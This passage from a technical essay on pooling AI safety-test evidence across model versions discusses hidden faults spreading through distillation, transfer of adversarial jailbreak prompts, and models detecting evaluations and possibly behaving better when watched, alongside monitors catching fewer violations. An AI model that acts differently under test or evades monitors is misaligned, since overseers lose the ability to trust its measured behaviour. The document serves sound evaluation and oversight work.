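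The mathematics shows why the shared base matters. Let teacher and student start from the same weights, and let training move the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. If J describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in the weights, the teacher's outputs shift by about JΔ_T. One small training step that makes the student imitate those outputs, with step size α, moves its weights by

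Δ_S ≈ α JᵀJ Δ_T, so Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ α |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it, whatever the training text is about. The same imitation step does not guarantee this if the student starts from different weights.

Developers often train new models on text that older ones wrote, so a hidden fault could spread between models that share a base, even if staff screen the text. The experiments used a deliberately altered teacher and a large amount of its output, while real training mixtures are more varied. The results still give analysts a reason to check every model built on the same base for a predecessor's known faults. Faults are much less likely to spread this way once a developer trains a new base from scratch.

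Weaknesses to hostile prompts also carry over, though unevenly. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed prompts on open models and then tried them on commercial ones. Their strongest combination of prompts got harmful replies from GPT-3.5 on about 87% of requests, from GPT-4 on 47%, from the first Claude model on 48% and from Claude 2 on 2%. Prompts that worked on an old version are therefore worth trying on its successor, but the old success rate is of little use for estimating the new one, because it can fall from 48% to 2% in one release.

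### Equal scores can hide different behaviour

Comparing versions is fair only if the test affects them in the same way, but models increasingly notice when they are being tested, some more than others. In a UK government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

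Suppose a model suspects a test in a fraction s of test runs. Let m₁ be its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects a test and m₀ its rate when it doesn't. Then

test score = s × m₁ + (1 − s) × m₀.

In real use, where suspicion should be rarer, the rate of harm will be closer to m₀, the rate of misbehaviour when the model thinks a task is real. Suppose that two versions both misbehave in 2% of test runs, and that both behave perfectly whenever they suspect a test. If the old version suspects a test in half of the runs, its m₀ is 2% ÷ 0.5, or 4%. If the new version suspects one in 96% of them, its m₀ is 2% ÷ 0.04, or 50%. Despite having the same test score, the new version misbehaves 12.5 times as often when it thinks a task is real.

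That example is a worst case, because a model can consider that a situation *might* be a test without believing it is one, and may act the same way regardless. In general, the score divided by (1 − s) is only an upper limit on m₀, and small differences in suspicion barely affect that limit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an Anthropic audit that used readings of the models' internal states. Awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. With a test score of 2%, moving from 36% to 43% would raise the upper limit from 3.1% to 3.5%.

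cheema objects that Anthropic's system card gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect on behaviour. The direction isn't obvious. A model that thinks nothing around it is real might take more liberties, and a test would then make it look worse than it is in use.

Testers could report misbehaviour separately for runs with and without signs that the model suspects a test, and compare versions only on the runs without them. This can leave little data. If a model suspects a test in 96% of 1,700 runs, only 68 remain, and finding no misbehaviour in those would put the upper limit on its rate at about 4.4%. The remaining runs may also be unusual. More realistic tests would help more. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays real conversations, should remove many of the clues that reveal a test, but removing them is harder for long tasks with live tools.

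Comparisons of records from actual use can also mislead, because monitors may catch a different share of violations in each version. The AI Security Institute finds that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Suppose monitors catch 90% of an old version's 100 violations and 60% of its successor's 150. Both records show 90 violations, although the new version committed 50% more. Before comparing such counts, an analyst needs to check separately how much the monitors miss for each version.

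### Which harms are stable enough to borrow on

Sharing evidence is most justified between products that run the same weights. Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's because they are the same underlying model. Merging their records is reasonable for behaviour that the extra safeguards don't affect, but the records should stay separate for help with hacking or biological weapons, where the safeguards account for the whole difference between the two products.

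Partly borrowing evidence from the previous version looks defensible for common faults in ordinary chat when the new release keeps the same base, the extra training did not target the fault, and both versions showed similar levels of suspicion on the same test. GPT-6.2 Astra's mostly unchanged scores support this, but they cover only one pair of releases. Sycophancy and other traits that depend on the balance of reward signals need a fresh measurement after every update, even one that looks trivial, because GPT-4o's sycophantic update also kept the model's name and was supposed to be minor.

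The rate at which agents break rules varies too much between versions for a new model's estimate to borrow much from older data. It fell more than tenfold between some recent Claude releases and could presumably rise as fast, so a bias term would have to allow for a very large change in either direction. Older results are still useful for choosing what to test. Similarly, testers should keep the hostile prompts that worked on earlier versions and measure their success rate again on the new one.

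For harms that depend on capability, evidence that an earlier version was dangerous applies to its successor more reliably than evidence that it was safe. If an earlier version could give real help with a cyberattack, its successor probably can too, unless the developer has removed the ability or blocked its use. An earlier version's failure to help is only weak evidence that a more capable successor will also fail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its own analysis. Such a change could happen even after a long run of versions that lacked a capability.

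## Fitting a hierarchical model to several versions

An analyst who has judged that several versions' rates for some harm are exchangeable still has to work out how far the old record should move the estimate for the new version. A hierarchical model bases this on how much the versions' true rates differ from one another, rather than on an arbitrary fraction, such as counting each old conversation as a third of a new one.

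### The two levels

The lower level describes the tests within one version. If version v has a true failure rate p_v and fails y_v out of n_v independent tests, then

y_v ~ Binomial(n_v, p_v)

where "~" means "follows the distribution". The upper level describes how versions differ. It works with the log-odds of each rate, θ_v = ln(p_v / (1 − p_v)), and treats them as draws from a normal distribution:

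θ_v ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here μ is the typical log-odds in the lineage and τ is the *between-version spread*, the standard deviation of the true log-odds across versions. Log-odds are convenient because, unlike rates, they can take any value. For rare harms, adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the rate by a roughly fixed factor, so adding 0.7 roughly doubles the rate. About two thirds of versions have rates within a factor of 1.35 of the typical rate if τ is 0.3, and within a factor of 2.7 if τ is 1.

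As τ approaches zero, the versions become identical and the hierarchical model merges their records. As τ becomes very large, the old versions carry no information about the new one and have no effect on its estimate.

### The weighted average

In its 2026 draft guidance, FDA explains that a simple hierarchical model estimates each group's result as a weighted average of the group's own result and the overall one. For AI versions, let x_v be the observed log-odds, ln(y_v / (n_v − y_v)). Its sampling variance, the part of its uncertainty that comes from running a limited number of tests, is approximately

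s_v² = 1/y_v + 1/(n_v − y_v)

For a given τ, the estimate for version v is

θ̂_v = w_v × x_v + (1 − w_v) × μ̂, where w_v = τ² / (τ² + s_v²)

and μ̂ is the average of all the x_v, each weighted by 1/(τ² + s_v²). A version with a lot of data has a small s_v² and mostly keeps its own result. A version with little data moves towards the average, which statisticians call *shrinkage*.

Suppose three predecessors, A, B and C, failed 20, 14 and 17 of 2,000 tests each, and the new version has failed 6 of 300. With τ = 0.3, so that τ² = 0.09, the calculation starts from these figures:

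| Version | Failures | Observed rate | x_v | s_v² | 1/(τ² + s_v²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 2,000 | 1.00% | −4.595 | 0.051 | 7.12 |
| B | 14 of 2,000 | 0.70% | −4.955 | 0.072 | 6.18 |
| C | 17 of 2,000 | 0.85% | −4.759 | 0.059 | 6.70 |
| New | 6 of 300 | 2.00% | −3.892 | 0.170 | 3.85 |

Averaging the x_v with the weights in the last column gives μ̂ = −4.621, a rate of 0.97%. The new version's own result gets a weight of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.170) = 0.346, so

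θ̂ = 0.346 × (−3.892) + 0.654 × (−4.621) = −4.369

which converts back to a rate of 1.25%. With τ = 1, the weight on the new version's own result rises to 0.855 and the estimate to about 1.8%.

| Method | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 2.0% | 0.9% to 4.4% |
| Partial pooling, τ = 1 | 1.8% | 0.9% to 3.8% |
| Partial pooling, τ = 0.3 | 1.25% | 0.7% to 2.1% |
| Full merging | 0.90% | 0.7% to 1.2% |

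Shrinkage is reasonable because an extreme result from a small sample is often partly luck. A version with a true failure rate of 0.9% would fail six or more of 300 tests about 6% of the time. But the new version may really fail twice as often as its predecessors, and the same calculation would then shrink its estimate by just as much, hiding part of a genuine warning.

Shrinkage also changes the estimates for the predecessors. With τ = 0.3, the estimate for version B rises from 0.70% to 0.81%, because the other versions, including the new one, did worse.

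For rare harms, s_v² is close to 1 divided by the number of failures, so if a version has k failures, the weight on its own result is about kτ² / (kτ² + 1). For example, six failures and a τ of 0.3 give 0.54/1.54, or 0.35. The weight therefore depends on how many failures testers have seen, and running more tests raises it only if they find more failures. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) derives this formula for insuring self-driving cars and shows that it has the same form as the "credibility" weights that insurers have used since around 1970.

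Neither the shortcut nor the weighted average works when a version has no failures, because the log-odds of zero are undefined. The analyst then has to fit the two levels directly, usually with software that draws thousands of samples from the posterior. Direct fitting is also better for any small count, including the six failures here, but the weighted average makes it easier to understand what the software does.

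### How many tests were borrowed?

"Partial pooling with τ = 0.3" doesn't tell a reviewer much about how heavily an estimate leans on old data. In its 2010 guidance on medical devices, FDA suggests reporting an *effective sample size*:

ESS = n × V1/V2

Here n is the number of new observations, V1 is the variance of the estimate without borrowing, and V2 is its variance with borrowing. Subtracting n gives the number of observations borrowed.

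In the example, n is 300 and V1 is 0.170. V2 has two parts. One is the uncertainty that would remain if the analyst knew μ exactly, w × s², and the other comes from having to estimate μ:

V2 = w × s² + (1 − w)² × Var(μ̂)

Var(μ̂) is 1 divided by the sum of the weights in the last column of the first table, or 0.042. With τ = 0.3, V2 is 0.059 + 0.018 = 0.077. The effective sample size is about 664, so the analyst has borrowed about 364 tests. With τ = 1, V2 is 0.151 and the analyst has borrowed about 38 tests.

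Both figures are far smaller than the 6,000 tests run on the predecessors, but FDA would still question the larger one. The agency warns that a prior may be too informative if the number of patients borrowed exceeds the number in the new trial, and here the 364 borrowed tests exceed the 300 run on the new version. The simplest remedy is to test the new version more.

The number of borrowed tests also depends on the scale used to measure variance. The figures above use the variance of the log-odds. Using the variance of the failure rate instead would give more than 1,000 borrowed tests for τ = 0.3, because pulling the estimate down also shrinks its variance on that scale. Analysts who report an effective sample size should therefore state the scale.

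### Why τ is hard to estimate

The choice between τ = 0.3 and τ = 1 changes the number of borrowed tests almost tenfold, but data from four versions can't determine which value to use.

Data from the three predecessors alone suggest that τ is zero. If all three had the same true rate, their failure counts would typically differ from the average by about four, and the actual counts of 20, 14 and 17 differ by less. Adding the new version raises the usual estimate of τ to about 0.22, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 1.7. The data favour τ = 0.3 over τ = 1 by only about five to one, so a moderately strong prior belief could outweigh them.

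As Littlewood and Wright found with software products, learning how much versions differ requires testing more versions, so further tests of the old ones would barely help. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely parallel problem in rankings of AI agents on 22 benchmarks. Each agent combines a model with a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. Nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each, too few to estimate precisely how much scaffolds matter. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

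Hardy and colleagues responded by also fitting one statistical model to all nine benchmarks together. An AI developer could similarly estimate τ from many harms at once, if it has reason to think their rates vary by similar amounts between versions. The earlier sandbox results are a reason for caution, because the drop in misuse across Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 implies a τ of 1.6 or more. If failures in the running example varied that much, the 6,000 old tests would be worth only about 15 new ones.

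### Choosing a prior for τ

In a full Bayesian analysis, the analyst gives τ a prior and averages over its values. A common choice is a *half-normal* prior, which is the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero. Its scale sets how large τ is likely to be. In the running example, a scale of 0.1 gives an estimate of about 1.0% for the new version, close to the result of full merging. A scale of 0.5 gives about 1.2%, and a scale of 1 gives about 1.3%.

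All three priors appear in published work and can look like harmless defaults. One example in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses a prior with a scale of 0.1 for the spread between two AI models. Each model gave at least 257 answers on every benchmark and thousands on some, so the estimates stayed close to the raw scores. In a safety analysis with six failures, the same prior would nearly erase the estimated difference between the new version and its predecessors.

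Jang reduced the prior's scale from the usual default of 1 to 0.5 because the predictions for new cities spanned several orders of magnitude. That may be acceptable for setting an insurance premium, but when the question is whether a new version is safe, a very wide interval may be correct, and its width is a poor reason to change the prior.

The prior on τ also determines how well the hierarchical model protects against misleading old data. Disagreement between old and new results reduces borrowing only if the analyst estimates τ rather than fixing it, because the disagreement then raises the estimate. Had the new version failed 30 of 300 tests, the estimate would have risen from 0.22 to about 1.4, and the new version's own result would have received 98% of the weight. The protection is weak at 6 of 300, because the estimate stays low enough for heavy borrowing even though the new version's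 observed rate is more than twice that of its predecessors.

FDA may ask applicants to repeat an analysis with other priors for quantities like τ. If the old data still have too much influence, the agency suggests a prior that expects a larger spread, or one that rules out values of τ below some minimum. A minimum is easy to explain for AI versions, because it means not assuming that any two releases are nearly identical, however similar their past results look. More elaborate methods, such as power priors and mixture priors, directly control how much the analysis borrows from the old data.

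### With only one predecessor

With a single predecessor, the analyst has only one observed difference between versions from which to estimate both the spread and the new version's rate. FDA advises that with one previous study and one new one, the prior for the variance between studies may have to be "fairly precise", because the data provide little information about it. In practice, the analyst has to choose a narrow range for τ and justify it with outside evidence, such as differences between earlier releases in another lineage.

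Suppose only version C's record exists. Both C and the new version may depart from the typical rate, so the variance of the true difference between them is 2τ². The prior for the new version's log-odds is then centred on C's result, −4.759, with a variance of

s_C² + 2τ² = 0.059 + 0.18 = 0.239

if τ is 0.3. Combining this prior with the new version's 6 failures in 300 tests gives an estimate of 1.4% and about 213 borrowed tests. With τ = 1, the estimate is 1.9% and the analyst borrows about 25.

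More data on C can reduce only the first term, s_C². Even if developers knew C's rate exactly, differences between versions would limit the analyst to borrowing 283 tests with τ = 0.3 and about 26 with τ = 1.

In 2022, the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment that prevents repeat infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*, after a trial whose main analysis borrowed data from one earlier study. But both studies tested the same product, while two AI versions are different products.

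### Adding a trend

When versions come in order and the analyst expects steady change, the upper level can include the trend term introduced earlier:

θ_v = a + b × v + e_v, with e_v ~ Normal(0, τ²)

τ now measures how far versions deviate from the trend line, and the new version's estimate shrinks towards the line's prediction instead of the overall average.

In the running example, A, B and C are versions 1, 2 and 3, and the new version is 4. With τ = 0.3, the best-fitting line has slope b = −0.085, so each release multiplies the odds of failure by about 0.92. The line predicts a failure rate of 0.72% for version 4. But the 95% interval for the multiplier runs from 0.54 to 1.56, so we can't tell from the predecessors whether the lineage is improving or getting worse.

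Because the prediction is so uncertain, the new version's own result carries more weight. Including a trend raises the estimate from 1.25% to 1.5% and reduces the number of borrowed tests from 364 to about 117, a loss of more than two thirds, even though the predecessors show hardly any trend. Leaving the trend out means assuming that the slope b is exactly zero. An analyst with outside evidence that changes between releases are small can put a prior on b and recover part of the loss.

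### After release

The posterior for the new version can serve as the prior for monitoring it in use. With τ = 0.3, that prior is centred on 1.25%. If reviewers then check 1,000 real conversations and find 20 failures, the estimate rises to about 1.7%. Starting instead from the τ = 1 posterior, centred on 1.8%, gives about 2.0%. The two estimates are now closer together, and would continue to converge as evidence from real use accumulated.

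This step works only if the pre-release tests resemble real conversations and the model does not behave much better when a conversation looks like a test. If either condition is doubtful, the analyst should add a bias term to account for the difference between the test rate and the rate in use.

The posterior already includes the predecessors' data, so the analyst should not add their records again during monitoring. For the next release, the analyst should add the monitored version's complete record to the hierarchical model as a fourth predecessor and refit it, rather than reuse the posterior unchanged, because the next release's rate may differ. The extra version also improves the estimate of τ.

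### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

Evaluators of AI models have begun to use hierarchical models, mostly to share evidence between tasks. HiBayES, free software from the UK AI Security Institute (Luettgau et al., 2025), uses the same binomial and log-odds structure described above. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. A plain average over all the questions would mostly reflect reasoning, which had five times as many questions, while the hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two accuracies.

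Another of their examples is a benchmark for agents, where models tended to either succeed or fail on every attempt at a given task. An ordinary binomial distribution does not allow for this, so the team used a *beta-binomial*, in which each task has its own success rate. Safety failures may cluster in the same way. If the new version's six failures all came from one prompt, the sampling variance of 0.170 would be too small.

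Luettgau and colleagues also say that experience with models "from the same family or developer" can guide the choice of prior. This is the idea behind borrowing across versions, but their examples compare models from different developers, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on capability tests, rather than successive versions of one model.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models, fitted with HiBayES, with three simpler methods. One of these, the *cluster bootstrap*, resamples whole groups of results. On an agent benchmark, its estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times as sensitive to the amount of data as those of the hierarchical models. The paper notes that hierarchical models are still "largely absent from AI evaluation practice". The US standards agency NIST has recommended considering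 a related family of statistical models, described in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). NIST found that these models measure uncertainty more efficiently when well specified, but need more assumptions about the data.

Some of this work concerns safety. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory tasks, which matters for biological weapons. Its analysis shares evidence across five tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) predict how often a single fixed system would succeed over many more attempts by sharing evidence across the tasks or prompts it was given.

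A strong prior can decide the result of such an analysis. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, simulated two models, of which B was slightly better than A. Resampling the test data could not separate them, while a hierarchical model correctly favoured B. But it did so largely because its priors already favoured B. They were centred on 50% accuracy for A and 52.5% for B, and each carried as much weight as about 4,000 questions. A developer who assumes that each release is safer than the last could build that conclusion into the prior without noticing.

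Evaluators often have an AI model grade thousands of answers and people check only a few. For this setting, *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) proposes learning from other tasks how the automated grades relate to human ones, then correcting the result with human labels from the task in question. The tasks therefore share information about the grader rather than the rate being measured. Emmenegger and colleagues warn that simply averaging the corrections across tasks would bias the results. Applied to successive versions, their approach could let evaluators reuse what they learned about the grader's errors from earlier releases, while still measuring the new version's behaviour afresh. That may often be easier to justify than assuming that the behaviour has carried over.

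None of these language-model studies pools safety evidence across successive versions of the same model. The closest case is Jang's analysis of self-driving cars, which includes a separate effect for each software version. It covers 648 crashes involving Waymo cars in four US cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. When Jang predicted each city's crashes from the other three, partial pooling did far better than merging all the cities, with a log-likelihood of −28 compared with −133 (closer to zero is better).

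That comparison supports partial pooling across cities, but the evidence on versions is much weaker. The crash reports distinguish only three software versions, and one of them accounts for about 99% of the records. Jang's estimate of the spread between versions is 1.02, and the dominant version's estimated crash rate is about 14 times that of the older one. However, Jang calculated the rates from Waymo's published mileage, which is not broken down by version. A version that drove nearly all the miles would have nearly all the crashes even if it was no more dangerous than the others, so the estimated spread may mostly reflect how much each version was driven. AI developers can avoid this problem by recording the harms and the number of conversations for every version.

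## Setting how much earlier versions count

A hierarchical model sets the amount of borrowing indirectly, by estimating how much versions differ. With other methods, the analyst directly reduces the weight of the old record, which is called *discounting*. FDA's 2026 draft guidance explains why this is often necessary, using trials in children as an example. If adult results went into the prior at full weight, they would meet the usual criteria for success on their own, and they would often overwhelm the children's results. Thousands of tests of earlier AI versions can likewise overwhelm a few hundred tests of a new one.

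*Static discounting* borrows the same amount regardless of the new data. *Dynamic discounting* borrows more when old and new results agree and less when they don't. FDA notes that static methods are easier to design. Dynamic methods give some protection against *prior-data conflict*, meaning new data that would be surprising if the prior were right, but the analyst has to choose how to measure agreement and how quickly borrowing should fall as agreement worsens. The power prior is static in its basic form, while the mixture, commensurate and elastic priors are dynamic.

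In the running example, the three predecessors failed a combined 51 of 6,000 tests (0.85%), and the new version failed 6 of 300 (2.0%). The calculations below pool the predecessors' results, which ignores any differences among them.

### The power prior

Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed raising the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

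prior(p) ∝ L(p | old data)^a₀ × π₀(p)

Here p is the failure rate, L is the likelihood and π₀ is the analyst's prior before seeing the old data. Old tests count in full if a₀ is 1 and not at all if it is 0.

For pass-or-fail tests, the result is a *beta distribution*. Beta(a, b) carries about as much information as a failures and b passes. If the old versions failed y₀ of n₀ tests and π₀ adds no information, the power prior is

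Beta(a₀ × y₀, a₀ × (n₀ − y₀))

Counting each old test as a tenth of a new one gives Beta(5.1, 594.9). Adding the new version's 6 failures and 294 passes gives Beta(11.1, 888.9), with a mean of 11.1/900, or 1.23%. Other choices of a₀ give very different answers:

| a₀ | Old tests counted | Estimated failure rate | Probability of exactly 6 failures in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60 | 1.8% | 3.1% |
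| 0.05 | 300 | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| 0.1 | 600 | 1.23% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 3,000 | 0.95% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 6,000 | 0.90% | 3.1% |

The last column gives the probability of the new version's result under each prior. This probability hardly changes, although the estimated rate doubles from the bottom row to the top, so the analyst can't use the new data to choose a₀. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* calls the difficulty of choosing this number the major criticism of the method.

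Ibrahim and Chen also treat a₀ as unknown and give it a prior. They tried this on an AIDS trial with 183 patients, borrowing from an earlier one with 823. Three priors with the same mean, 0.5, gave posterior means for a₀ of 0.02, 0.09 and 0.13. A prior with a mean of 0.99 gave a posterior mean of 0.53, and it was the only one of the four for which the 95% interval for the treatment's effect excluded zero. They recommend trying several priors for a₀, including some that give the old data little weight. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* describes a later variant, the *modified power prior*, which adds a scaling constant. The analyst still has to choose a prior for a₀.

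Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models*, show how to get a guide value for a₀ from a hierarchical model. The connection is easy to see with a single predecessor, such as version C. On the log-odds scale, a power prior increases the variance of C's result from s_C² to s_C²/a₀, while a hierarchical model increases it to s_C² + 2τ². The two match when

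a₀ = s_C² / (s_C² + 2τ²)

a₀ is about 0.25 when τ = 0.3 and about 0.03 when τ = 1. The right fraction also shrinks as the old record grows. If C had failed at the same rate in ten times as many tests, a₀ would be about 0.03 even with τ = 0.3. A fixed fraction such as one tenth is therefore dangerous for AI developers, whose old records can be enormous. A tenth of 700,000 old conversations is 70,000, far more than a test of a new version might include.

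### The robust mixture prior

A mixture prior allows for the possibility that the old record doesn't apply to the new version:

prior(p) = w × π_old(p) + (1 − w) × π_vague(p)

The first component comes from the old data and the second expresses little or no knowledge. The analyst chooses w, which FDA interprets as the probability that the old data are applicable. *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information* (Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues, 2014) proposes a version in which the first component is a hierarchical model's prediction for a new study, based on several old ones.

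The new data then change the weight to

w′ = w × m_old / (w × m_old + (1 − w) × m_vague)

where m_old and m_vague are the probabilities of the new data under each component.

Suppose the analyst gives equal weight to the discounted prior, Beta(5.1, 594.9), and a flat prior. The weight on the old data then rises from 0.5 to about 0.92, even though the new version's failure rate is more than double the old one. The estimate is 1.3%, barely higher than with the discounted prior alone.

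The old data keep most of the weight because the flat prior predicts the result very poorly. It treats a failure rate of 70% as being as likely as one of 2%, so every possible count from 0 to 300 failures has the same probability, 1 in 301, or 0.33%. Six failures are also unlikely under the old-data component, but their probability there is 4.0%, twelve times as high. The weight on the old data would fall below 0.5 only if the new version failed at least 10 of its 300 tests, almost four times the old rate.

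Making the second component vaguer can make this worse. Suppose it is a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, centred on the old rate. The weight on the old data ends up at about 0.47 with a standard deviation of 1, 0.86 with 10 and 0.98 with 100. Each increase moves probability from plausible rates to implausible ones. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, identify this as a case of *Lindley's paradox*.

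A weak but realistic second component works better. For example, Beta(1, 117) has the same mean as the old record but carries only as much information as 118 tests. When it replaces the flat prior, the weight on the old data stays at about 0.5 and the estimate rises to about 1.5%.

Weru and colleagues found that the centre of the second component can also strongly affect errors, so analysts have to justify its centre, width and shape together with the starting weight. They also examined a shape with heavier tails than a normal distribution, which lets the analysis drop the old data completely when the conflict is large. In a milder conflict, the posterior can have two peaks, one near the old rate and one near the new. Its mean may then fall between them, at a rate that neither record supports. Weru and colleagues regard two strong peaks as a sign of unresolved conflict, so analysts should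 plot the posterior as well as report its mean.

### The commensurate prior

Hobbs and colleagues proposed the *commensurate prior* in 2011. It treats the old and new rates as different and centres the new one on the old. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* gives a form for failure rates on the log-odds scale:

θ_new ~ Normal(θ_old, 1/κ)

A large κ means the two rates are probably close, so the analysis borrows a lot, while a small κ allows them to be far apart. The analyst has to choose a prior for κ, which the data then update.

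In the running example, the old log-odds are −4.759. The estimate for the new version is about 1.2% if the standard deviation of the difference, 1/√κ, is 0.3, and about 1.8% if it is 1. The data are only about 1.4 times as likely under the larger value, so the prior for κ largely determines the result.

Running more tests on the old versions would barely help to set how much they should count, just as it barely helps to estimate τ. *Elastic Priors to Dynamically Borrow Information from Historical Data in Clinical Trials* (Jiang, Nie and Yuan, 2020) explains that the same limit applies to power, commensurate and robust mixture priors, because the information about how much to borrow depends on the number of old studies rather than the number of patients in each.

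### The elastic prior

Jiang and colleagues instead fix the rule for borrowing in advance. They first calculate a *congruence measure*, T, which is larger when old and new data differ more. For pass-or-fail data they use the chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of counts. An *elastic function* then turns T into a fraction between 0 and 1:

g(T) = 1 / (1 + exp(a + b × ln T))

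Ignoring a small initial prior, the prior is Beta(g × y₀, g × (n₀ − y₀)). It looks like a power prior, but its weight, g, depends on how well the two records agree.

To set a and b, the analyst asks experts how large a difference between the old and new rates would make borrowing inappropriate, then simulates many sets of new data, some with the old rate and some with rates higher or lower by that amount. The values of T in these simulations show where borrowing should be nearly complete and where it should almost stop. Jiang and colleagues choose the exact cut-offs by weighing statistical power against false positives.

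Suppose the simulations suggest borrowing 99% at T = 1 and 1% at T = 10. In the running example, T is about 4.2 and g is 0.24. That still borrows about 1,450 of the 6,000 old tests, nearly five times the number of new ones, and the estimate is only 1.05%.

Jiang and colleagues also offer a simpler rule that borrows all the earlier evidence below a cut-off and none above it. With a cut-off of T = 3, five failures in 300 tests would give an estimate of 0.89%, while six would give 2.0%, so one more failure would more than double the estimate. A developer who could set the cut-off after seeing the results could pick one that gave the conclusion they wanted.

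With enough data on both versions, an elastic prior borrows fully if their true rates are equal and discards the old record if they differ. The other three methods lack this guarantee. But borrowing is meant for new versions with little data, where the guarantee may not hold. FDA adds that the elastic prior's flexibility can make it hard to justify any particular function.

### Signs of borrowing too much

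FDA's 2010 guidance gives two ways to judge whether a prior borrows too much. One is to compare the number of observations borrowed with the number collected. Counting each old test as a tenth of a new one (a₀ = 0.1) borrows the equivalent of 600 tests, twice the 300 run on the new version, so even this discounted prior may be too informative. Setting a₀ to 0.05 would make the two numbers equal.

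The figure above is a plain count. FDA's variance formula gives about 260 borrowed tests on the log-odds scale and more than 1,100 on the failure-rate scale, so analysts should choose the scale before they see which one looks best. Under the 2026 draft, analysts using dynamic methods should report the effective sample size across the whole range of plausible results, because the amount borrowed depends on the data. With the smooth elastic function above, it could range from almost none to nearly all of the 6,000 old tests.

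FDA also considers the probability of the claim before any new data arrive. This probability should not be too high, and in particular should be lower than the posterior probability required for success. Otherwise, a favourable prior could mask unfavourable new results.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that the new version's failure rate is below 2%, which requires a posterior probability of at least 95%. Under the Beta(5.1, 594.9) prior, the probability that the claim is true is about 99% before testing. If the new version then fails exactly 2% of its tests, the probability falls only to 97%, so the developer can still make the claim. With a flat prior and no borrowing, the probability after the same tests would be about 40%.

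A mixture prior can pass this gauge too easily. With equal weights on the old-data prior and the flat prior, the claim's prior probability is only 51%, because the flat prior gives almost no probability to rates below 2%. Yet the posterior probability is 92%, which is below the threshold but far closer to it than the new version's own results justify. Both gauges are useful warnings, but passing them does not show that the amount of borrowing is right.

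### Detecting prior-data conflict

The most direct check is to calculate how often the prior would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the new version had the same failure rate as its predecessors, it would have about a 5% chance of failing six or more of 300 tests. That chance is about 8% under the discounted prior and 98% under a flat prior. A vaguer prior is harder to contradict, so analysts should run this check against the full old record as well as the discounted one.

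With several old records, the analyst can use the gap described in the earlier checklist, which FDA calls a *gap statistic*. In the running example, the new version's rate is 2.00% and the closest earlier rate is version A's 1.00%, so the gap is one percentage point. By comparison, each earlier version's rate is within 0.15 points of another earlier version's.

Part of that difference comes from sample size, because rates measured in 300 tests vary more than rates measured in 2,000. The analyst therefore has to calculate the probability that exchangeable versions would produce a gap at least as large, which FDA calls a *Bayesian p-value*. A simple version of the calculation holds the old rates fixed and predicts the results of another 300 tests. A gap of at least one point then requires six or more failures. This happens about 5% of the time if all versions have the same rate, about 9% if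 τ is 0.3 and about a quarter of the time if τ is 1. Whether the gap looks suspicious therefore depends on how much the analyst already expected versions to differ.

These checks often miss real changes. Suppose the analyst investigates whenever the new version fails six or more tests. If its true failure rate were 1.7%, double the old rate, it would fail that many only about 40% of the time. FDA's 2026 draft recommends simulating trials in advance, with different degrees of conflict, to examine how the planned analysis performs.

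### What to do about a conflict

The analyst should first report the new version's results without borrowing from earlier versions, and then look for an explanation. The new failures might all come from one prompt, the automated grader might have changed, or testers might have given the new version harder tasks. If the cause is a measurement problem, correcting the records may remove the conflict. If the analyst finds no such explanation, the most likely reasons are chance and a real change in the model, and more tests of the new version can help tell them apart.

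The rule for how much to borrow should be written before the results arrive. In a footnote to its 2010 guidance, FDA suggests using no earlier data if the new rate differs from the old one by more than a fixed amount. Its example is a control group that has far fewer serious adverse events than the previous one. Borrowing the older, higher rate could then make the device under test look safer than it is. For a new AI version, a similar rule might exclude the predecessors' record if the new failure rate is at least double theirs. This rule would apply in the running example.

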